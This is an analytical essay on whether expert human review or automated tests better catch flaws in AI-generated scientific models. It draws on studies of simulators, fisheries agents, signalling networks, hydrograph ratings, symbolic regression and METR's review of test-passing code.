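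Repeated review takes more expert time. If each review takes four hours, reviewing a model at five points takes 20 hours, so a team with a fixed number of expert hours could review only a fifth as many models as it could with a single review at the end. pAI-Econ-claude has six scheduled human reviews, plus three more if the researcher uses its numerical stage. Frequent review can also turn into routine approval. Liu and colleagues compared review schedules using scripted guidance. When the schedule stopped at all 23 stages, most of the guidance was approval, and the papers scored lower than those from a schedule with a few well-chosen stops.

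Repeated involvement also makes the reviewer less independent. Suppose the ecologist said in week one that the model could leave out cyclones. By the final review she is partly checking her own decisions, and she is unlikely to object to that one. In Sargent's arrangement, the independent team examines the developers' test results and reports problems but doesn't build the model. This helps keep the team independent, although its feedback still shapes the model. A second expert who first sees the model at the end would be more independent, if the modeling team can find and pay for one.

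### Does the order change the result?

An example with invented numbers can separate the effect of having two checks from the effect of their order. Suppose a team has 100 models, of which 20 are flawed. Automated tests catch 75% of the flawed models and a reviewer catches 60%. Both pass all the sound models, and the team drops any model that fails either check.

If the tests run first, they catch 15 of the 20 flawed models. The reviewer then examines the remaining 85 models and catches 3 of the 5 flawed ones, leaving 2. If the reviewer goes first, she examines all 100 models and catches 12 of the 20 flawed ones. The tests then catch 6 of the remaining 8, again leaving 2. The team releases a flawed model only if both checks miss it, and the models that both miss are the same in either order, so the only effect of running the tests first is to save 15 reviews.

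The argument for putting review last assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding the flaws that tests miss as at finding other flaws. That may be too optimistic, because an obviously wrong curve is easy for both the tests and the reviewer to reject, while a plausible but wrong mechanism is hard for both to detect. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them. AI checkers can have the same problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers AI-assisted economic theory, warns that its protocol would not detect a flawed intermediate result if the AI that proposed it and the AI that checked it shared the error.

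Suppose the reviewer catches only 30% of the flawed models that the tests miss. If the tests come first, she catches an average of 1.5 of the remaining 5 and leaves 3.5. If she still catches 60% of all flawed models, she must catch 10.5 of the 15 that the tests would also catch. When she goes first, she leaves 4.5 models that the tests can catch and 3.5 that they can't. The tests then remove the 4.5, leaving 3.5 again. Shared blind spots let more flawed models through, but the number is the same in either order.

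The order of tests and review changes the outcome only if it changes how the reviewer behaves. In the earlier case without shared blind spots, this would happen if seeing "tests passed" lowered her detection rate from 60% to 40%. With tests first, she would then catch 2 of the 5 remaining errors and leave 3. With review first, she would have no test result to see, so 2 errors would remain after both steps, as before.

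| Assumption | Flawed models left, tests first | Flawed models left, reviewer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 60% of all flawed models, including those the tests miss | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer catches 30% of the flawed models that tests miss | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "Tests passed" lowers the reviewer's detection rate to 40% | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, reviewing first prevents one flawed release but requires 15 extra reviews. That is worthwhile if the model will guide a vaccination campaign, but perhaps not if it will illustrate a lecture. Test results could also help the reviewer by directing her to the weak parts of a model. If that raised her detection rate to 80%, testing first would leave only 1 flawed model.

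The team could also use the saved time to review the remaining models more carefully. Spreading the hours for 100 reviews over 85 models would give each about 18% more review time, which might make up for some of the lost detection. Alternatively, the team could run the tests first and withhold the results until the reviewer had written her verdict. If she received only passing models, she would still guess that they had passed, so the team would have to include some failing ones and give up part of the time saved.

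The calculation ignores the fact that teams often fix a flawed model and try again. Catching a flaw early may therefore save fitting time even when the number of flawed releases is the same. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally serious, which they aren't.

### When a search picks the model

Assuming that 20 of every 100 models are flawed might be reasonable for a team that builds each model with care. An evolutionary search tries so many structures that the proportion may be completely different.

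Now suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and only 10 are sound. The tests pass all 10, along with 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Roughly 60 models pass, and only about 17% of them are sound. This result is worse than in the earlier example, even though these tests reject 95% of flawed models instead of 75%, because flawed candidates outnumber sound ones by 99 to 1 before testing.

Adding the reviewer who catches 60% of flaws would leave about 20 flawed models and 10 sound ones, so two thirds of the models she approved would still be wrong. If the team instead improved the tests until only 0.5% of flawed candidates passed, about 5 flawed models would remain alongside the 10 sound ones, even without expert review. In a pipeline like this, experts' time may be better spent writing tests than reading finished models.

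The assumption that tests pass every sound model is optimistic. If they wrongly failed 2 of the 10 sound models, only about 14% of the passing models would be sound.

Picking the best-scoring of the 60 models helps only if sound models tend to score better, and because of equifinality they may not. Virgolin and colleagues also point out that a complexity penalty doesn't account for choosing the best of many candidates. With enough tries, a model with the wrong structure can score well by luck.

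Programmers face a version of this problem when an LLM retries a task until its code passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled this with a penalty for code that passes but contains subtle bugs. More attempts soon brought little benefit and could make the result worse. The LLM solved the easy tasks within a few tries, which left the harder ones, where wrong code was more likely to pass. The 5% in the example can therefore change with the difficulty of the task and with the LLM, even if the tests stay the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of coding problems that an LLM's accuracy is correlated with how often its wrong answers pass.

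METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured what experts think of AI work that has passed tests, though the work was software rather than scientific models. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at AI-written solutions to problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

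Maintainers can refuse working code because it is badly written, so the result doesn't mean that half the code was wrong. The AI agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as METR notes. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that nearly everything that passes is sound.

Flawed models can therefore be rare or common at the last step. In the first example, about 1 in 17 of the models that reach the reviewer after testing is flawed. In the search example, 5 in 6 are. Neither the reviewer nor the team can tell which situation they are in just from knowing that the models passed their tests. The team could find out by having an expert examine a random sample of passing models in detail, including ones the search ranked low, before routine sign-off begins.

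## What evaluations of AI-generated models have found

Measuring how many passing models are wrong requires correct answers that the models didn't have. Researchers have obtained these from a second simulator for business processes, laboratory experiments for cell biology, a marking scheme for fisheries, and the code's maintainers for software. Mistakes that only a person could have found are a reason for expert review, but where a simple test would have found them, the team should write the test.

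### Right about the past, wrong about a change

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested Vouch, their software for checking what-if answers, on 62 simulators that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written on three platforms. They ran a fixed set of what-if questions on each simulator that covered the relevant process, for a total of 7,056 simulator-question pairs. The simulators produced answers for 90% of these pairs, and 277 of the answers were wrong.

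Counting wrong answers in a random process takes some care because many simulators draw random numbers one after another. Removing one loan applicant changes the numbers that everyone after her gets, so the two runs differ for reasons unrelated to her. The researchers instead tied each random number to a particular applicant and step, and printed it in the description of the process. Suppose applicants with numbers below 0.5 go left at a fork. An applicant with 0.4 goes left, but she has to go right if a question lowers the cut-off to 0.3. A reference simulator used these fixed numbers to compute the correct answers, and a second program, written from the rules alone, agreed with it on all 240 questions about loans and pharmacies.

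The loan simulator that assumed every form took one day was one of the 62, and it had received a perfect score on its platform's own check. When a question specified that an applicant finished the form in one second, the program still used a full day. The error also affected other applicants who were waiting for the same staff.

Most of the wrong answers, 195 of 277, were to questions that changed the stated share of cases going each way at a fork. One question asked when a certain loan case would end if 30% of cases at a fork went one way and 70% the other. All six loan programs from one platform gave 47,253 seconds (about 13 hours), the time in the records. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds (more than two days). The programs had not applied the new shares, and comparing their output with the records could not reveal this error because the shares never varied there.

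This differs from the problem with the two herd models, because the description of the loan process stated exactly what should happen at a fork, and the code didn't do it. In modelling terms, these programs failed verification. A careful programmer could have found this without knowing anything about loans.

Biology is a harder case because nobody has a complete set of rules for how a cell works. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues asked LLMs to rebuild three signalling networks that biologists had assembled by hand from the literature. A signalling network represents how a cell passes on a message. For example, a hormone binds to a receptor, which activates a protein, which eventually switches on a gene. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the list of genes in each network and asked which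 ones stimulate or inhibit which others. Each LLM did this ten times per network, working through the list in batches. After each batch, the standard prompt included the words "That looks great!" regardless of what the LLM had produced.

The generated networks contained between 24% and 65% of the reactions in the handmade ones. The LLMs did well on textbook steps, such as a growth factor binding to its receptor, and worse on steps that depend on cell type. The researchers then turned the networks into equations and simulated published experiments in which scientists had disturbed the cells, for example with a drug.

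| Network | Experiments | Handmade model correct | Generated models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of heart muscle cells | 114 | 95% | 6–33% |
| Activation of fibroblasts (cells that form connective tissue) | 83 | 82% | 17–22% |
| Response of cells to stretching | 171 | 78% | 6–15% |

The generated models did much worse on the experiments than on the count of reactions. One likely reason is that a signal has to pass through every link on its route. If each link had a 60% chance of being in the model, independently of the others, a route of five links would be complete only about 8% of the time. Real links aren't independent, but Tewari and colleagues also suspect that gaps in critical pathways limited the accuracy. An expert who recognised most of the links in a generated network could therefore greatly overestimate how well it predicts the response to a drug.

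The scores in the table leave out links that the LLMs proposed but the biologists had not included, some of which may be real. Restoring these links made little difference to the heart and stretching models but substantially improved the fibroblast models. The LLMs also worked from memory, with no measurements to fit and no chance to correct a model that performed poorly. A pipeline like AIME's provides both the measurements and the chance to make corrections, so these percentages don't predict how well it would do.

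The same team asked the LLMs for a model of the core metabolism of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one of the most studied organisms in biology. This time the LLMs supplied 64–91% of the reactions, but most of the resulting models either had no feasible solution or predicted that the bacterium could not grow on any of the foods tested. A few of the Gemini and Claude models came close to the handmade one. An expert would add very little at first, because one simulation is enough to reject a model that predicts no growth on any food.

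### What it took to find the mistakes

Vouch found most of the wrong answers in the loan and pharmacy programs without having the right ones to compare them with. When the shares of cases taking each route at a fork change, it looks up the earliest case that must now take the other route and checks whether the program has moved it. None of the six loan programs had moved it. Vouch therefore withheld their answers and recorded the failure so that it could also withhold later answers about the same kind of change.

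| Check | Wrong answers, OTF-Tools (24 programs) | Wrong answers, DEVS-Gen (22) | Wrong answers, coding agent (16) | Questions answered, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own check | 243 | 34 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Exact match with recorded history | 202 | 5 | 0 | 85.1% |
| Vouch | 0 | 5 | 0 | 80.1% |

The tests had to match the kind of change in the question. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tried a version of Vouch that tested randomly chosen kinds of change, it left 205 wrong answers, barely fewer than the 207 that survived the comparison with history. The improvement came from tests specific to forks and staffing. The researchers wrote these themselves, one for each kind of change, and settled them before running any of the reported questions. Finding these errors therefore required people to work out in advance what a correct program must do when a fork changes, but nobody had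 to read the 62 programs.

With the extra tests, Vouch removed 202 more wrong answers than the history check alone, but also 153 more correct ones. Nearly all of the benefit was on OTF-Tools, a platform that turns a process description into a simulator. On the other two platforms, Vouch removed about 30 correct answers and no wrong ones that the history check had missed. A team that seldom sees wrong answers might reasonably skip Vouch.

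The coding agent, the simplest of the three arrangements, provides the study's best evidence against routine expert review. A single Claude model wrote a simulator from the specification and ran it once on an example. The resulting 16 programs answered nearly 98% of 1,824 questions, and every answer they gave was correct, so expert review would have had no wrong answers to prevent on these questions. None of the factory simulators from any platform gave a wrong answer either.

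At the other extreme, three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) wrote programs on OTF-Tools, and about 70% of those programs' answers were wrong. Vouch let through answers to only 4% of the questions. The rate of wrong answers ranged from zero to about 70% depending on the LLM and the platform, so the 4.4% rate for the Claude programs together is specific to that mixture of programs. The researchers had revised OTF-Tools because the original often failed on their documents for mechanical reasons.

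No human reviewers took part, so the study can't show whether an expert given an hour would have noticed the unused durations in the loan program. It also used processes whose rules and random numbers were all written down. A test of a reef model would need an equivalent of the rule at the fork, such as how starfish numbers should change when the number of fish doubles, and for some reefs nobody knows this.

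People did find the mistakes in a test of AI agents on fisheries science. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* is an author's account of the study, which Brown and colleagues published in *Fish and Fisheries* in 2026. The agents had three tasks: relate fish abundance to coral habitat, fit a growth curve, and calculate yield per recruit, which is the catch a fishery can expect from each young fish that joins the stock. The researchers ran each task ten times with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the open-weight model Kimi K2, and Kimi K2 again on better-performing hosts. They scored accuracy, code and the written report against a marking scheme. Newer models have replaced all of these.

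Both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality (deaths from causes other than fishing) to the first age class in the yield calculation, despite explicit instructions not to. Suppose 1,000 young fish join the stock and natural mortality is 0.2 a year. The first age class should contain 1,000 fish and the second, without fishing, about 819. If the code subtracts a year of deaths too early, the first class contains 819 and the second 670. Every age class, and therefore the predicted catch, is about 18% too low. But because the error is the same at every level of fishing, the yield curve keeps its shape and still peaks at the correct level of fishing, so someone looking at the graph would have no reason to object.

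The agents also omitted a routine statistical check. In the coral task, several habitat measurements rose and fell together (collinearity), which makes it hard to tell from a regression which of them matters to the fish. The researchers deliberately left the collinearity check out of the instructions to see whether the agents would do it anyway, and none did. The regressions still ran, and the results looked coherent. When two such measurements have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty about each one's effect is roughly three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a manager could easily protect the wrong feature of the reef.

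Software could have caught both mistakes. A test could require the first age class to equal the number of recruits, and standard statistical packages can measure collinearity with one line of code. No one asked the agents to run these checks. This supports involving a fisheries scientist, but a scientist who wrote the two tests beforehand would have caught these mistakes in every run without reading any of the reports.

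The models in this study are old, but newer models have made a similar mistake. In the Vouch study, some of the programs written by newer Claude models replaced the durations in the records with a standard value. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the account of the older study doesn't give a rate for comparison.

Seascapemodels recommends running an agent several times and comparing the results, since accuracy varied a lot between runs. This should catch occasional mistakes, but it will be less useful for mistakes that an LLM makes consistently. Agreement can be misleading, as it was when the six loan programs all answered 47,253 seconds. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had more success comparing different methods. They asked an LLM to work out each answer directly from the rules and records, and accepted an answer only if the LLM and the program agreed on it. That left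 33 wrong answers but cut the share of questions answered to 67%.

### Broken code and untidy code

METR's study of software is the only large comparison here in which human reviewers examined work that had already passed its tests. Maintainers could reject a change for a functional failure, either because it didn't fix the problem or because it fixed the problem but broke something else. They could also reject a change that worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

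The equivalents in a starfish model would be a predation term with the wrong sign, a correction to the coral equation that introduces an error into the starfish equation, and variables named x1 to x9. Bad names are worth flagging because they make the next mistake harder to find, but they don't change the forecast.

METR recorded the main reason for each rejection, and the mix of reasons changed from one AI model to the next. Many more changes passed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Maintainers therefore found functional failures that the tests had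 missed, but for some models, much of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted was due to code quality.

METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to something they would accept, and counted anything above 80% as a success. Scores on this measure were still only about half those from the automated tests, which suggests that the maintainers weren't just rejecting changes over minor flaws. However, a change that works but needs a thorough rewrite could also score below 80%, so this measure doesn't isolate functional failures.

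The reviewers were inconsistent too. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. The maintainers would have accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore scaled the results, so that an AI model whose changes were approved 34% of the time scored 50%. Scaling reduced the gap between tests and maintainers from 35 percentage points to 24. A team that relies on one expert's verdict can't make this correction, and won't know whether a rejection is due to the model or the reviewer.

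Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and thought the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. People had screened these tests to remove unfair ones. A research team that writes its own tests in a week can't assume they will reject valid solutions as rarely.

METR had maintainers review changes but had no independent record of which changes were faulty, so it couldn't measure how many faults the maintainers missed. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' tests while reviewing, and the human-written changes averaged about 17 lines, far shorter than most scientific models. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had an independent record of the faults but didn't use human reviewers. Measuring what an expert adds to a good set of tests would require giving experts the faulty simulators from that study and counting the faults they find.

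### AI models as reviewers

An LLM can also review a model and raise objections, at a much lower cost than an expert. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested Claude Haiku in three roles. In the first, it read a program and the records of a run, then gave a single verdict on the program for every question about that run. In the second, it also read the question and the program's answer. In the third, it could also run the program before deciding. To compare each version fairly with Vouch, the researchers took the answers Haiku was most confident about, up to the number that Vouch had accepted.

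| What Haiku could do | Accepted answers that were wrong, Haiku | Accepted answers that were wrong, Vouch |
|---|---|---|
| Read the program once, without the question | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Read the program, the question and the answer | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Read all of these and run the program | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The version of the Haiku reviewer that was not shown the question had a task much like end-of-pipeline review, and it performed worst. When it decided for itself how much to accept, it rejected almost a quarter of the answers, and 3.3% of those it accepted were still wrong, compared with 4.4% with no reviewer. A human expert might do better than Haiku, but would also have to guess which changes people will later ask about. A program that works well for questions about staffing may be useless for questions about forks.

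Being able to run the program helped less than one might expect, because Haiku ran it for only 42% of the answers and decided the others by reading. Sonnet, the stronger model, ran it for 11 of 50 (22%).

Sonnet's verdicts were nonetheless better. Given the question and the answer, it accepted 94% of a sample of 101 answers, and all the answers it accepted were correct. Vouch accepted 84% of the same sample, also with no wrong answers among them. The sample contained at most four wrong answers, so this is closer to a tie than to a win for Sonnet, but it suggests that results from a small, cheap LLM may understate what a better one can do. Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability that the answer is right, did worse than Haiku when given the same information. The only other figures on Jev's accuracy come from the company that sells it.

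All these error rates come from the people who built Vouch, who wanted it to do well. They reduced the risk of bias by fixing the questions, prompts and tests before the main run, though they added some of the judges later. They also point out that Claude models helped to write the reference simulator, wrote the programs and judged the answers. If the models all misread the same rule, a wrong answer would count as correct even with the prompts fixed in advance. Several independent checks make that unlikely for this study, but a team that uses one company's models to write and review a reef model usually won't have a reference simulator to check against.

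The strongest argument for automated reviewers is that they can check every answer. Haiku cost less than half a cent and took about half a minute per answer, and Vouch needed only one or two extra runs of the program. At five minutes per answer, a person would need about 530 hours to check the 6,352 answers the Claude-built programs gave. A check that runs each time someone asks a question is better than an expert's one-time approval of the model, provided that the check covers the kind of mistake the model makes.

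Checks based on physical laws are attractive because the laws hold for every model in a field. NIMMGen's verification agent uses such checks, and Vouch requires stock and unfilled orders in a simulated factory to add up within each day's capacity. These constraints can be effective. For many of the failed *E. coli* models, no set of reaction rates satisfied all the requirements at once. But a check based only on physical laws would pass both herd models and a yield calculation that starts the deaths of young fish a year early, because all three account for every animal. For the check to reject them, somebody would also have to specify when the herd species stops breeding or when the fish deaths should start.

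It would also have to judge whether a flaw matters. Every model leaves something out, so a reviewer who objects to every simplification is no more useful than one who objects to none. *SIRIS* (2026) tests LLMs on this distinction by having them choose a design from a fixed list, using evidence from a computer-system simulator with a known limitation. The problems come in pairs. In one, the design supported by the simulator's results is the right choice despite the limitation. In the other, the workload is different and the limitation makes that choice wrong. An LLM that always follows the simulator gets only one of the pair right, and noticing the limitation isn't enough to solve both.

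The herd example would make a good pair of test cases. Suppose that crowding reduces births, so model 2, which attributes the slowdown to deaths, is wrong. Its forecast for the untreated herd is still correct, so a reviewer should let the warden use it. But it forecasts 37.5 animals with the contraceptive when the true figure is 75, so a reviewer should stop the warden from using that forecast. The same pair would test human experts equally well, who may be good at spotting what a model leaves out but much worse at judging whether the omission affects the decision.

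### When the rules change

People often reuse models after conditions have changed. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested this by adding one worker to a team in the loan and pharmacy processes without rebuilding the programs. The programs answered 94% of the questions under the new rules, and 47% of those answers were wrong. Vouch withheld every answer because none of the programs reproduced the new records. This avoided errors but also discarded the roughly half of the answers that were correct. Accepting an answer only when an LLM's own reading of the rules agreed with it worked better here, because it kept answers to 47% of the questions and all of them were correct.

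When the researchers only reworded the rules, Vouch tested the programs again and released answers to 72% of the questions, none of them wrong. The history check alone released answers to 78%, including 35 wrong answers.

In both cases, the checks used records from the new conditions. A reef team might wait years for such records. If a heatwave kills much of the coral, the old model will still reproduce the old measurements, so the team can't detect a problem by comparing the model with measurements until divers have collected new ones. An ecologist who knows that starfish starve without coral can immediately tell the team to check what the model does when coral is scarce.

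## How well experts judge whether a model is plausible

An ecologist who knows that starfish starve without coral can help a team only if she applies that knowledge correctly to the model she is reviewing. Researchers in several fields have asked experts to rate models, or the curves and equations that models produce. How much these studies show about the experts depends on what the researchers compared the ratings with. Comparing them with a standard measure of error shows whether people favour the same curves that software ranks highest. Testing whether people can recognise a wrong structure requires models whose structure is already known to be right or wrong.

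### Judging curves

Hydrologists often judge a model by its hydrograph, a plot of a river's flow over time. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this habit on a large scale in *In Defense of Metrics*. Their website showed visitors a river's measured flow over two years and two simulated flows, labelled only "Model 1" and "Model 2". Visitors chose the simulation that matched the measurements better, or answered that both were equally good or equally bad. Every five comparisons, the website displayed an instruction to focus on overall flow, high flows or low flows.

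The simulations came from 13 models of rivers around the Great Lakes and covered years the modellers had not used for calibration. In the main phase, 622 people submitted 14,586 ratings, or about 23 each. Two thirds worked in academia and the rest in industry or the public sector. The researchers recruited them mainly through Twitter and email, and the website was open to anyone, so the participants' expertise was self-reported.

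| Type of model | Number of models | Comparisons won (overall flow) | Median Kling–Gupta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 87% | 0.82 |
| Hydrological models calibrated to each river | 7 | 49–68% | 0.74–0.79 |
| Hydrological models calibrated to a whole region | 5 | 22–36% | 0.45–0.62 |

The Kling–Gupta score is a standard measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect match. People ranked the three types of model in the same order as the score did, but the two rankings differed for some of the models calibrated to each river, which had similar scores.

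The raters clearly preferred a neural network that had learned from data how weather relates to river flow. Unlike the other twelve models, it has no explicit equations for physical processes that a hydrologist could compare with what she knows about a catchment. The raters could not have known this from the curves, and nobody had asked them about it. Their preference is good evidence that the network predicts flow well, but it is no evidence about whether any model represents soil or groundwater correctly.

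Individual ratings were much less consistent than the overall ranking. In a second phase, 32 people gave 589 ratings on a smaller set of comparisons, so that several people judged the same pair of curves. Two people judging the same pair gave the same answer 43% of the time, compared with about 30% if they had chosen at random but used each of the four answers as often as the participants did. A person's answer matched the majority vote of the other raters 51% of the time. The sensible ranking of 13 models therefore came from averaging thousands of unreliable judgements, which a team with one reviewer cannot do.

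Agreement was lowest for "equally good," the answer that most resembles approving a model. When one person gave that answer about two simulations, another gave it only about 15% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 28% for "equally bad." A reviewer at the end of a pipeline usually has one model and has to decide whether it is good enough, so her judgment may be less dependable than the ranking in the table.

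Gauch and colleagues also looked for contradictions. If people prefer model A to B and B to C, they should not prefer C to A. Of 2,507 such sets of three ratings, 66% were consistent, compared with 48% for random answers. The three ratings in a set could come from different people, so some contradictions may only reflect different tastes.

Gauch and colleagues also trained two programs to predict the ratings, one from 14 standard measures of each simulation and the other from the curves themselves. The first was right 51% of the time and the second 50%. The researchers conclude that the measures together capture whatever people consistently look for in a hydrograph. They recommend that hydrologists rely more on the measures and keep visual inspection as a "sanity check".

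That conclusion is reasonable for choosing between curves, but the near-identical percentages are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The program that saw the curves had to learn what to measure from fewer than 15,000 noisy ratings, and might have learned something more from a larger set. The raters also knew nothing about the river. A hydrologist who knew that a dam opened upstream in 2013 might reject a simulation for a reason that none of the 14 measures covers. Three of the researchers had built the winning network, but because the labels were anonymous, it is hard to see how that could have influenced the ratings.

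The results of an earlier survey were less favourable to error measures. In *Comparing expert judgement and numerical criteria for hydrograph evaluation*, Crochemore and colleagues (2015) compared the opinions of 150 experts with 60 numerical criteria and found that no single criterion could replace the experts. Gauch and colleagues agree, since their claim is about a set of measures used together. They also describe a 1993 study in which 63 experts sorted simulations into categories from perfect to unusable. The numerical criteria in that study were better at identifying the simulations that experts liked than the ones they rejected.

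Ecologists can agree more closely than the hydrologists did. *LLM-based Evaluation Policy Extraction for Ecological Modeling* reports an experiment in which three experts compared predictions of crop growth and carbon dioxide exchange. Their agreement was between 0.58 and 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By a rough calculation, the hydrologists' 43% is about 0.2 on the same kind of scale, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Standard measures of error ranked the crop curves much as the experts did (a correlation of about 0.7) but matched their rankings poorly for carbon dioxide (about 0.2). One reason may be that experts care most about the growing season, while a standard measure counts every day equally. The test used only five curves, so these correlations are imprecise.

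The researchers made the "predictions" in this experiment by distorting one year of measurements from an American farm site. They added noise, shuffled slices and stretched parts of the curve. The experts could therefore agree quite well about which prediction was better even though no model or mechanism had produced any of them.

No study that asks people to compare curves can distinguish between models that produce the same curves. The two herd models do, so if the website had shown them, the right answer would have been "equally good". That answer would not have helped a warden choose a dose of contraceptive.

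### Judging equations

An expert has to see a model's equations to judge its structure. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition between programs for *symbolic regression*, the automated search for an equation that fits data. The programs had to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state, and the score included an expert's opinion. The organisers ran each program ten times on each task and kept the equation that scored best on test data.

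The only rater was an infectious disease researcher who co-authored the paper. For each model, she saw the equation, the name of the program that wrote it, the model's fit, a simplicity score, and plots of the predictions against the actual numbers. She then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The main results don't show whether she trusted the accurate models more, because they give only a combined score for each program, which merges accuracy, simplicity and trust. Even a strong relationship between accuracy and trust would be hard to interpret, because she had seen the accuracy figures before she gave her rating. A reviewer could produce a strong correlation without reading the equations, just by converting the accuracy figures to a five-point scale.

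The winning program produced what de Franca and colleagues call a simple, plausible linear model with one interaction between variables. Such a formula can forecast the next few days well without representing how people infect one another, so someone can trust its forecasts without believing that it describes the epidemic. No true equation for COVID-19 in New York was available to check the model against. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that the expert had to decide for herself what makes a model interpretable, and that she couldn't compare the models in pairs because the number of pairs grows too quickly. Eight models make 28 pairs, and 24 models make 276.

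The same competition had another track, for which the organisers had invented the true equations. In one task, the true equation used only the odd-numbered variables out of 20. The best-ranked solution used five variables, two of which were irrelevant. No expert rated the equations in this track, so neither track had both expert judgement and known answers. Experts would have had little to contribute here anyway, because a variable called x6 has no scientific meaning.

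In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) built test problems from established laws of physics, with realistic ranges for each quantity, and ran several symbolic regression programs on them. They recruited 23 volunteers who had or were studying for doctorates in fields from physics to nutrition. For 24 of the problems, the volunteers rated how similar the programs' equations were to the true one, from 1 ("completely different") to 5 ("equivalent").

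Matsubara and colleagues compared these ratings with two automatic scores, R² and *edit distance*. R² measures how well an equation's predictions fit the data. Edit distance measures how much two equations differ in structure. Software writes each equation as a tree of symbols and counts how many symbols it has to insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. It then divides this count by the number of symbols in the true equation and caps the result at 1.

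For example, friction equals a coefficient μ times the force N pressing two surfaces together. The tree for this law has three symbols: the multiplication sign, μ and N. If a program writes μN + a, where a is the area of contact, recovering the law requires deleting two symbols, the plus sign and the a. The distance is these two deletions divided by the law's three symbols, or about 0.67.

The volunteers' ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance, so they tended to give higher ratings to equations that were structurally closer to the truth. The correlation with R² was almost exactly zero, so they weren't simply rewarding good fit. But the correlation with edit distance accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings. The choice of problems may also have helped push the correlation with R² to zero, because the researchers picked cases in which the equation with the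 best fit and the one with the best structure were different.

A more serious limit is that the volunteers could see the true equation, so they were judging similarity, which is much easier than judging plausibility. A reviewer of a generated reef model has no correct version to compare it with and must supply one from memory.

Even comparing two equations by eye can be difficult. In the competition, one program wrote 0.4(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) + 10.37 where the true equation was 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1. They look unrelated, but multiplying out the brackets in the first gives the second, with a constant of 0.995 instead of 1. Software can do this rearrangement instantly, so it makes sense to simplify equations before anyone reads them.

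The physics problems also show why having experts read equations could be useful. Matsubara and colleagues made a second version of each problem with irrelevant variables added to the data. One program, DSR, fitted many of these almost perfectly, but about 45% of its near-perfect equations used at least one irrelevant variable. Another, E2E, used an irrelevant variable in every one of its near-perfect equations. A physicist who saw the area of contact in a law of friction would probably object. The volunteers had no chance to make such objections because their task was to compare each equation with an answer they already had.

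### Agreement with an expert's food web

Another way to use expert judgement is to compare a generated structure with one that experts built earlier. *AI-Driven Knowledge Synthesis for Food Web Parameterisation* compares the output of SPELL, the food-web companion to AIME, with a model of the Great Australian Bight that Fulton and colleagues published in 2018. It reports that 92.6% of SPELL's assignments of species to groups were at least partly correct. It also reports that SPELL identified 82% of feeding links, slightly lower than the 85% that Spillias gave in his keynote.

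The figures in this comparison measure how closely the LLM reproduced a food web that experts had made for their own purposes. No expert rated SPELL's webs. Measuring agreement is a sensible first test, since a tool that disagreed with specialists about most of the links would be no use to them. But agreement with experts doesn't guarantee accuracy, and there are several reasons to distinguish the two in this case.

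One problem is that the expert web is itself a model. Ecologists rarely have stomach contents for every species in a region, so they fill gaps with data from elsewhere or from related species. SPELL draws on global databases such as FishBase. If its sources and the experts' sources contain the same mistaken record that a certain fish eats squid, the false link will appear in both webs and count as a success. The experts may also have left out a real link, and if SPELL includes it, it will be counted as an error.

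The signalling networks in the last section indicate how large such errors can be. Tewari and colleagues label a handmade network "Ground Truth" when they score the LLMs' reactions against it. Yet the handmade networks got as many as 22% of the simulated experiments wrong, and an LLM that copied them perfectly would have had the same errors. Simulating the experiments provided a check that did not depend on the opinion of whoever drew the network, and SPELL's comparison has no such check.

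The percentages also don't reflect some errors. As in the BEAMS tests, extra links don't count against the tool, so a web in which everything eats everything would score 100%. A generated diet can also be completely wrong and still fall within the tolerance of 0.2 on diet proportions. If a predator eats ten kinds of prey in equal amounts, each makes up 10% of its diet, so a generated diet with zeros for all ten would be within the tolerance for every one.

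The reference web and the tool aren't entirely independent either. Beth Fulton, who led the 2018 model, co-authored the 2025 conference talk with Spillias and colleagues on modelling marine ecosystems with generative AI. This doesn't cast doubt on the figures, and teams naturally use models they know well, but a comparison with a web from an unconnected group would be more convincing.

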